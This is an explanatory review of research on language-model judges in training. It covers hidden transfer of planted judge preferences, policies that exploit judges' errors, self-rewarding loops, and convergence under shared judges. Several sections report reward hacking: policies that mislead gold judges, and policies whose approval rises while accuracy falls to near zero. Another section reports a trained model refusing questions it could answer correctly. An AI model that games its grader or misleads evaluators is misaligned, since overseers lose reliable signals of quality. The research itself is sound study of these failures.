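A judge's ordinary preferences are hard to isolate, so some researchers give a judge an artificial one and look for it in the trained policy. They build on work by Cloud and colleagues on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data with no visible connection to the trait. In that work, a model told to love an animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on the lists came to favor the same animal.

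*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference through its labels alone. The student, a copy of Qwen2.5 7B with no planted preference, wrote all the text, which consisted of five continuations of a short number sequence for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a system prompt stating that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

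The researchers scored each list by taking the judge's log-likelihood for it under the animal-loving prompt and subtracting the log-likelihood under a neutral prompt. They labeled the list with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. For example, a list with a log-likelihood of −39.6 under the cat-loving prompt and −40.0 under the neutral one would score +0.4. It would beat a list with −35.1 and −35.0, which would score −0.1, even though the second list is far more probable under either prompt. The subtraction removes nearly everything that would normally decide a judge's verdict and leaves the effect of the animal-loving prompt.

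The researchers then trained the student on these labels by DPO. They trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student on labels based on the neutral likelihood alone. To measure the students' preferences, they asked each one for its favorite animal in variations of a five-option multiple-choice question and averaged the normalized probabilities of the answers.

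| Animal the judge loved | Normal labels, change from control | Swapped labels, change from control | Gap after one round of DPO | Gap after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The student's stated preference moved toward cats and lions but barely toward pandas. The shift toward lions was larger than the +1.40 shift in a student trained on text by the lion-loving model itself, so one bit per pair can be enough to pass on a preference.

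In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists, the judge labeled them, and the researchers trained again. Magistrali and colleagues emphasize that the effect can strengthen with repetition, but whether it grew or shrank depended on the training method. With DPO, the gap between normal and swapped labels shrank for all three animals. When the researchers fine-tuned the student directly on its own preferred lists, the gap grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats and from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions, but stayed much smaller than with DPO.

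The weakest results came from the setting most like ordinary judging, in which the judge saw two lists and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The student trained on normal labels should have favored the animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did. It did so on 0% of the questions about cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, all in the wrong direction. A judge whose preference came from fine-tuning did better on lions and pandas but not on cats. The experiment therefore shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait when researchers construct them to isolate it, but not whether an ordinary judge's verdicts carry one.

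### A planted preference in the full score

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO with the judge's whole score as the reward. The students were Llama and Qwen models with one to two billion parameters, which wrote lists of decimal numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's starting model, to which the researchers had given a favorite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Its score for a list was the list's log-likelihood.

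GRPO changes a policy in many ways unrelated to the animal, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair began with the same weights and prompts, but their judges favored different animals. On 40 held-out items, the researchers measured the margin between the two animals' names, which is the difference in their log probabilities. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in this margin, so that any change common to both runs cancels. If the margin for "elephant" over "tiger" rises by 0.10 under the elephant judge and by 0.04 under the tiger judge, transfer is 0.03.

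That common movement was large, with a spread 1.4 to 8.5 times that of the animal-specific part. Much of it comes from using likelihood as the reward. For lists that follow the rules, the average reward equals, up to a constant,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P_J)-H(\pi)$$

where P_J is the judge's distribution over such lists and H is entropy, a measure of the policy's variety. The first term rewards movement toward the judge's distribution, and the second favors the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues saw when they rewarded likelihood. Because the judge was almost the same model as the student, the second effect dominated.

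Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 experimental conditions. They dropped two because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, they established transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, always toward the judge's animal, and an eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold. Some of the 17 used lists of only numbers, which could not spell out an animal's name.

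Transfer was small in these 18 cells, ranging from about 0.011 to 0.082, so the relative odds of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by 2% to 18%. The researchers also sampled answers in twelve cells. The student's choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Why an unrelated preference can travel

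Training a model to make one piece of text more likely also changes what it does elsewhere, because all its behavior depends on the same parameters. For each list, let k be how much the model would shift toward "elephant" over "tiger" if training made that list slightly more probable. Let d be half the amount by which the elephant judge's standardized score for the list exceeds the tiger judge's. To a first approximation, the first training step changes transfer by an amount proportional to the sum of d × k over all the lists, which depends on the covariance of d and k.

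Suppose four lists have d values of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If their k values are 3, 1, 0 and −2, the products sum to +1.1 and the student moves toward elephants. If the k values are instead −2, 0, 1 and 3, the sum is −1.1 and the same judge moves the student toward tigers. If k is unrelated to d, the student doesn't move systematically toward either animal. The judge's preference therefore transfers only if it affects the judge's scores and favors lists that push this particular student toward that preference.

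Kim and Choi found the planted preference in the judges' scores in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers that were larger or smaller. These biases often had little to do with affection. A judge prompted with "You hate" and the animal's name had largely the same number bias as one prompted with "You love", so most of that bias came from the name appearing in the prompt. In six cells where the researchers trained students under several versions of the prompt, the "love" version produced transfer in five, the "hate" version in three and a neutral mention in two.

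The match between d and k was less reliable than the bias in the scores, but it better explained where transfer occurred. Across 40 pairs of animals, those with a higher correlation between d and k at the start of training tended to show more transfer later (correlation 0.63). The initial correlation did not determine the outcome of individual runs, because the match could weaken or reverse as the student changed.

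The best evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer comes from an intervention on the reward. In two cells, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the result into the average of the two scores, c, and half their difference, s. They trained on

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

Setting α to 1 gives the normal reward, while setting it to 0 gives both students identical rewards for identical lists. Under this second setting, transfer fell by 0.107 in one cell and 0.084 in the other, which eliminated it, although the students moved as far from their starting point as before. Yet s had supplied only a few percent of the variation in the reward. In another test, replacing the scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order produced no detectable change in transfer.

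This result weakens an argument in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which describes agents trained to act as caregivers. A DeepSeek judge and the Qwen judge used in training ranked the agents' interactions similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 for every part of the reward. The paper concludes that the reward did not encode stylistic preferences specific to Qwen, and that training with the DeepSeek judge would have worked the same way. But a correlation of 0.84 leaves about 29% of the variation in one judge's ranks unexplained by the other's, and in Kim and Choi's experiments a much smaller disagreement was enough to change the student model's behavior.

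### Judges that are not the student's own model

Kim and Choi then replaced the judges with models from the other family, and separately with 8-billion-parameter models from either family. The planted preference still showed in the scores. But these judges favored different lists from the student's own model, and their animal-specific scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.12 or less. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other family, or in 16 combinations with the 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family.

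These negative results don't rule out a small effect. Still, the average effect was clearly larger with the student's own model than with the other family's. Developers usually train a policy with a different, larger model as the judge, so this hidden route probably matters most when a model judges its own answers, as in DeepSeek's pipeline.

Animal preferences fail to transfer between model families, but this is poor evidence that stylistic preferences would fail to transfer. A preference for elephants has no natural connection to a list of numbers, so it can transfer only if d and k happen to match. A preference for bulleted lists, however, is visible in the answers themselves, so rewarding it will usually make bullets more common on new prompts too, whichever model is the judge.

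*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) proposes using this more visible route to detect when someone has trained a model with a provider's judge. The provider would secretly adjust the reward slightly whenever an acceptable answer showed a trait that a classifier can recognize. A model trained on the scores should pick up the trait even though it generated all its own training text, and the provider could then test for it.

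Kim and Choi also tested traits that would concern a developer more than a favorite animal would. They paired judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive with judges that loved being polite, gentle or neutral, and had them score the same meaningless lists. Each of the 12 cells had 40 pairs of students, which answered questions about their own manner. Transfer was established at the final step in six cells, but in two of these the students had moved away from their judge's trait. In three Qwen cells, the students' self-descriptions shifted toward the judge's trait at some point in training, by at most about one percentage point. The measure was the probability that students assigned to statements about their manner, which may not match how rudely they would treat a user.

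### What carries over to new questions

Yue and Vance studied judges' ordinary errors on a task with known answers in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). In 814 GRPO runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". Answers the grader accepted earned 1, rejected answers earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included five open judges roughly the same size as the trained models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, an answer key, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers placed by hand.

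Students carried little of what they learned from individual verdicts over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorized what that judge would reward. On new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts carried over only slightly better. Students trained by graders that knew the answers got about one more answer in a hundred right than students that learned only from the majority vote of their own earlier samples.

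Whatever the student could recognize in a question, or in the shape of its own answer, traveled much further. Yue and Vance divided each effect on new questions by the same effect on training questions:

| What the grader paid for or rejected | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepted | 0.09 |
| Correct answers that a strict judge rejected | 0.17–0.27 |
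| Long answers | 0.67 |
| Correct answers to visible types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The clearest example concerns capitals of states that no longer exist. Before training, Llama could name 187 from a list of 270. During training, it correctly named only twelve such capitals, and a Qwen judge with a strict threshold rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to questions about 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously name, but it still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

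The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it, because at this threshold it accepted only answers above about 0.98. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

To test whether the twelve answers were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed table and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. With a lenient table that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them. With a stricter table, Llama refused 31% when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen's refusals rose from 15% to 76%. The 31% baseline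 shows that strictness alone makes Llama refuse some of these questions.

The Llama student distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than the OLMo judge that trained it. At the strict threshold, the judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the student's refusal rates were 89% and 5%. Training might amplify a style preference in the same way, so a judge that slightly favors closing summaries could produce a policy that adds one to almost every response. A panel of five judges had the same bias against answers about former states, and training passed it on as well.

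The results on the form of answers bear most directly on style. One artificial grader rewarded correct answers and, 80% of the time, wrong answers of at least five words. In all eight runs, the habit of giving long answers carried over to new questions. An ordinary judge with no planted preference had a similar effect. When Llama was trained with the OLMo judge, its answers to one set of questions grew from 15 characters to about 30 as it began to reply in full sentences. The change may have helped. Among the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, about a third of the new answers were right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key, though generous grading of the longer replies explains part of the difference.

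Both students changed in this way despite a KL penalty weight of 0.2, far above the 0.001 used in several other experiments. Llama adopted a form that its judge, OLMo, rewarded, but we can't say it came to resemble the judge, because the experiment doesn't show that OLMo itself would have answered in full sentences. The answers were also only a few words long. Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in open-ended writing. In their one attempt, on a task about refusals, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories.

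### A judge that rewards less machine-like prose

A judge may also reward writing unlike what language models usually produce. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, studied the stock phrasing that Chinese readers associate with AI. One example is the frame "not only … but even more", which appeared 3.24 times per thousand words in a sample of model-written essays and 0.12 times in essays by students.

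Qian trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the judge. The judge first had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right. It then compared pairs of the policy's short essays in both orders, and Qian kept the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. After DPO on 89 such pairs, the judge preferred the new model's essays to the original's in 18 of 24 comparisons, with two losses and four ties, a win rate of 0.833 if ties count as half. Repetition, the fault the judge had mentioned most often, disappeared, and the prose became more conversational.

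The policy also picked up a preference for shorter essays, which Qian had not asked for. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs. When Qian trained on a larger set of 240 pairs, the median length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. Using only pairs of nearly equal length raised the median only to 121, because conversational writing also tends to be brief. Qian then added a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the preferred essays probable. This raised the median to 156 characters and preserved most of the improvement in style, with a win rate of 0.771.

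The experiment suggests that a language-model judge need not pull a policy toward machine-sounding prose. The policy learned what the judge rewarded when prompted about this particular fault, including brevity, and what a judge rewards can differ from how it writes. However, the evidence covers only one small model and one kind of essay, and the same judge supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Qian had too few human ratings to confirm that people agreed with the verdicts. The study also did not compare the policy's essays with GLM's own, so the policy could have lost some of the stock phrases of AI writing and still have moved closer to GLM's style.

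## Resembling the judge and exploiting its errors

The score a judge gives can rise during training through resemblance, in which the policy comes to write as the judge would, or through exploitation, in which the policy finds answers that the judge overrates but would not write itself. The on-policy distillation run that ended in rambling was a case of exploitation, because the judge's own answers seldom rambled. The argument that trained models drift toward the judge's style depends on resemblance. Policies that exploit the same errors could also become alike, but without taking on the judge's style.

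### What a judge's score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the answer's quality, B is the judge's bias toward or against it, and ε is noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training while average quality stays level or falls.

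Resemblance and exploitation both belong in B. We can separate them roughly by writing

$$B(y)=\alpha f(y)+e(y)$$

where f is the answer's familiarity to the judge, α is the familiarity weight, and e covers the judge's other systematic errors. Resemblance raises f and exploitation raises e. The definition of reward hacking ignores this difference. It also leaves out a policy that becomes better and more like its judge at the same time.

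A real judge has many biases at once, so Wang, Hao and colleagues introduced one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or a fixed format. They used the ordinary score as a proxy for quality. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus while its ordinary score fell or levelled off.

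Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training. On HealthBench, a feature that was about equally common in good and bad answers (odds ratio 1.02) took hold at step 68, while one that was rarer in good answers (0.57) took until step 460. In the two runs without hacking, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. A judge's stylistic habit should therefore spread fastest when it already accompanies good answers, which is also when it is hardest to distinguish from improvement.

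### Why the training judge's score cannot decide

Suppose that four policies each raise their judge's average score from 6.0 to 7.0. The table shows where the extra point could come from.

| | No gain from the judge's other errors | Gain from the judge's other errors |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from resemblance | Quality +1.0 | Errors +1.0 |
| Gain from resemblance | Resemblance +1.0 | Resemblance +0.5, errors +0.5 |

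A developer who looks only at the training judge's score sees the same result in all four cases.

A developer with one policy and one judge can test for resemblance with a simpler form of the likelihood comparison described earlier, using a control model from another family. Suppose the average log-likelihood of the policy's text rises from −0.90 to −0.70 per token under the judge and from −1.00 to −0.95 under the control. Of the 0.20 gain, 0.05 reflects text that is more predictable in general, and 0.15 is specific to the judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the two likelihoods can move in opposite directions. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, OLMo-2's stories became more likely under its own final model but slightly less likely under the other family's base model.

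An authorship classifier can also help, but if it must choose among known authors, it will assign even very strange text to one of them. It therefore needs the starting policy and "none of these" among its options.

Scores from unrelated judges also help narrow down why the training judge's score rose. If only the training judge's score rises, better quality is an unlikely explanation, but the policy may have come to resemble that judge or be exploiting an error specific to it. If the other judges' scores rise too, the answers may be better, or the judges may all give higher scores to chatbot prose or make the same error.

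Human ratings can separate quality from bias, but not resemblance from exploitation. People also make mistakes that training can exploit. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes work in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. To tell resemblance from exploitation, a developer therefore needs to measure both quality and resemblance on the same answers.

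### Policies that persuade stronger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues examined whether better judges keep the reward in line with quality. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers used these judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

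Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned its top score of 9, but their scores from the gold judge declined. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from the gold judge prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Closer agreement with the gold judge before training does not explain the difference. On a fixed set of answers, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 0.88 for agreement with the gold judge (1 is perfect), and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 0.86. Agreement on existing answers is evidently a poor guide to how a judge will perform once a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

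The policies could earn high gold scores without giving good answers. When the researchers read about 100 answers from one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it consistently relied on misleading the judge. Changing the gold judge's prompt did not prevent this. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, also preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a better result than Gemini 2.5 achieved. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes the reasoning judges as having moved the hacking to the gold judge.

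This looks like exploitation, although the study did not measure whether the policies' text resembled any judge's. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and without that step the policies no longer earned high gold scores. The reasoning judges probably inherited some of the gold judge's weaknesses, which would make the gold judge a less independent check than it seems.

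In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They checked the judge's decisions with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three evaluators from different developers that agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three evaluators rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

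The weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The policies were apparently exploiting general weaknesses in rubric grading more than one judge's preferences. A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. According to *Checking the Checkers*, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, even when the policy had trained under the stronger judge.

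Developers have also encountered this problem outside experiments designed to study it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes training models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, reports that the policy learned to exploit its judge's biases. To counter this, the developers then based part of the reward on rule-based checks that the judge could not influence.

### Approval without accuracy

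Exploitation is easiest to see in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and the same model accepted or rejected them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, restricting its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

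Approval can be this high because most of the answers are wrong and the judge accepts most wrong answers. If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, it approves 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.91, or 92%, of the answers from a policy that is right 20% of the time. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate. When the model could reason at length and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about nine percentage points.

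As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward, not DPO itself, had caused the inflation. In a replication with Gemma as both policy and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. We would not expect such gains if the policy had only moved toward Qwen's way of writing, unless all the judges respond to a style that chat models share.

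Better evidence for exploitation comes from having the judge commit to its own answer before grading. It then accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the result. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it had been approving answers it would seldom have given. But the policy that gave those answers was the same model with its reasoning restricted, so what a judge "would write" depends on how developers run it.

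Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied how quickly and how far policies exploit a judge's errors. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO and no KL penalty. The judges came from several families, making 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

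To measure how deeply a policy had exploited its judge, Wang used

$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted late in training. For the smaller policy under a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h was 0.37. The better a judge had been at scoring correct answers above wrong ones before training, the lower h tended to be (rank correlation −0.69).

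The pace may instead depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Two planned comparisons went against this idea. In one, the pairing with the larger gap in ability reached the halfway point (h = 0.5) 3.5 times sooner. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so we can't attribute the smaller policy's failure to improve to the judges.

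The smaller Qwen policy found the judge from its own family the hardest to exploit. With this policy, h was 0.37 under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 under an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 under a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. This is the opposite of what would be expected if family preference had driven the acceptance of wrong answers. However, the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at spotting errors to begin with, which could have hidden a modest family preference.

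### When the policy is its own judge

Zhou's experiment is an example of self-rewarding training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four answers to each prompt, scored them out of 5 and trained by DPO on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The new model then repeated the process. Before the model trained on its own scores, GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 10% of the time. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred them 20% of the time, but the model had not improved at mathematics or logical reasoning.

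Under the scoring instructions, answers earned a point for being clearly written "from an AI Assistant's perspective", so if the model came to sound more like a chatbot, the cause could be that criterion rather than a preference for its own text.

Later work found that the gains can reverse. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found that answers grew longer with each round when there was no correction for length. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judged Llama model's length-adjusted win rate under an outside judge rose from 20.3% after one round to 21.8% after two, then fell to 16.9% after three. But self-judging can bring real improvement. In *RLSR* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 policy trained on integration problems with a frozen copy of itself as the judge improved by 8% before levelling off.

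Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, explain how both results can occur when the reward is the model's own log-likelihood. The optimal policy is then a sharpened version of the starting one. In the earlier example, sharpening changed the probabilities of three answers from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 5%. If only the first answer is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 78%. If only the second is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 17%. Self-reward therefore improves a policy when its more probable answers also tend to be the good ones. This is the most direct form of resemblance to the judge, because the policy moves toward the judge's own most typical answers.

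*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a policy for agreement among its own answers reinforces the errors it makes most consistently. A judge's rewards depended less on the policy's confidence overall, but could still depend on it strongly when the answers were wrong. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a policy rewarded for matching its own majority answer learned to agree with itself regardless of the problem.

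*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on style. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared every pair in both orders, and its overall preferences supplied the reward. Of the 101 writing features tracked, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation, while "because" and "even if" became rarer. Across all features, the amount of change correlated at 0.61 with how strongly the judge rewarded the feature. Bulleted items became more common even though the judge slightly disfavored them, so some changes had other causes.

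Moral judgment did not improve as the style became more decisive. On questions about the morals of fables, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the policy accepted a user's framing of a personal conflict somewhat more often. No human raters assessed the arguments, so the arguments may have improved in ways these tests missed. The researchers also never trained against a fixed judge, and could not tell whether the new style came from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general.

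Still, the policy did not get this style by imitating its judge. The two began as the same model, so the policy already wrote like its judge, and training moved it away from that style toward one that the judge scored higher. Comparing the policy's text with a frozen copy of the starting model could show how far it moved. If self-judging mainly concentrated the policy on its most typical answers, its later text should be more probable under that copy. If the policy developed a new register, its text could become less probable even as the judge's scores rose.

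## Convergence between models when developers share judges

When several developers reward their models with the same judge, the shared pressure may make the models more alike. Inter-model homogeneity is the similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt, and it is separate from repetition within one model. For example, two models are completely repetitive but never match each other if one always compares time to a river and the other always compares it to a thief. If both instead choose evenly among the same ten comparisons, neither is very repetitive, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other as often as two answers from the same model match.

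### Judges named in published recipes

GPT-4 was the first judge that developers shared. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset of 255,864 model answers with GPT-4's scores and comments, at least twice the size of other open datasets of its kind. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, 2025). The developers of Zephyr, one of the two model families in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, turned these scores into pairs for DPO. They took the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three (*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024).

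GPT-4's judgments may have mattered more than which models wrote the answers it judged. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares policies trained on answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the UltraFeedback pool, with 10,000 prompts for each group. The policies' overall performance hardly differed.

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its recipes in full, updated the procedure for *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities, and the developers averaged the ratings to choose the preferred answer. The final mixes contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000 and proposes having a larger model write every preferred answer and a smaller one write every rejected answer, so that no judge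 is needed.

The institute's next recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), combines these methods. For many of its DPO pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Habits that both Qwen models share should partly cancel, because DPO rewards the difference between the two answers. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. The developers noticed that it tended to prefer longer answers, so they limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat data. They also included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. A judge's stylistic preferences are less likely to decide the label when the answers differ widely in quality.

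Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used another judge, Qwen3 32B, which scored answers to general chat prompts between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against. These made up about a fifth of the training prompts for the reasoning model and 29% for the ordinary chat model. The developers removed the KL penalty, which limits a judge's influence, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can increase it.

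NVIDIA also built its judge on Qwen. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B to compare two answers, score each and rank them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge, based on the same Qwen model, that compared every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. The extra training may have changed Qwen's preferences, although Christian and colleagues found that differences inherited from a base model can survive extensive preference training.

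All the judges in these recipes come from two lineages, OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The research project *DEEPRUBRIC* used a newer Qwen judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That concentration is high, but the sample is only a handful of projects by developers who publish their methods. Judges from one lineage may also differ in which responses they rate highly. DeepSeek's model judges its own answers, so its pipeline has no shared judge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish comparable recipes for their current models, so outsiders can't tell which judges they use or how much weight the judges carry. If each of these companies uses its own models as judges, the overlap across the industry could be much smaller than the open recipes suggest.

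### Two policies under one judge

The formula for a single policy's optimum also shows what a shared judge does to two policies. Suppose two developers start from different reference policies, π₁ and π₂, but use the same reward and the same β. Training multiplies both policies' probabilities for an answer by the same factor, exp(r/β), before rescaling. The factor therefore cancels when we divide one trained policy by the other:

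$$\frac{\pi_1^*(y)}{\pi_2^*(y)}=c\,\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)}$$

The constant c comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer y, so the judge leaves all the differences in the policies' relative preferences unchanged. If the first policy favored answer A over answer B more strongly than the second did, it still does, by the same ratio.

Even so, the policies usually end up closer together, because both put most of their probability on answers the judge scores highly. One measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never give the same answer. The table shows two policies that choose among three answers. The judge's reward multiplies the middle answer's odds against each of the others by eight. In the last row, the second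 developer uses a different judge, which favors the third answer just as strongly.

| | First policy | Second policy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50%, 30%, 20% | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.30 |
| After training, same judge | 16%, 77%, 6% | 6%, 77%, 16% | 0.10 |
| After training, different judges | 16%, 77%, 6% | 4%, 7%, 89% | 0.82 |

With the shared judge, the first policy remains 2.5 times as likely as the second to give the first answer, but both now rarely give it. The comparison with different judges matters because developers who give up a shared judge will usually adopt another one. If the second judge had also favored the middle answer, the result would have been the same as with a shared judge. Sharing a judge therefore makes models more alike only to the extent that the developers would otherwise have used judges with different preferences.

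As the policies become more similar to each other, each one also repeats itself more. Before training, two answers from different policies match 29% of the time, and two from the same policy match 38% of the time. After training under the shared judge, the figures are 62% and 63%. A study that measured only matches between policies would find a large increase without showing that much of it came from each policy's narrower range.

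Training with a shared judge can also push policies apart. Suppose one policy gives the judge's preferred answer 10% of the time and the other gives it 1% of the time, a distance of 0.09. If the reward multiplies the odds of that answer by ten, the rates rise to 53% and 9%, and the distance grows to 0.43. Multiplying the odds by thirty widens it to 0.54. Only much larger multipliers bring the policies back together. With a multiplier of a thousand, the rates are 99% and 91%.

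Sampling can widen the gap in practice. In groups of eight answers, the judge's favorite would initially appear in 57% of the first policy's groups but only 8% of the second's, so the first policy would have far more chances to learn it. The first model might then pick up a new habit from the shared judge long before the second does.

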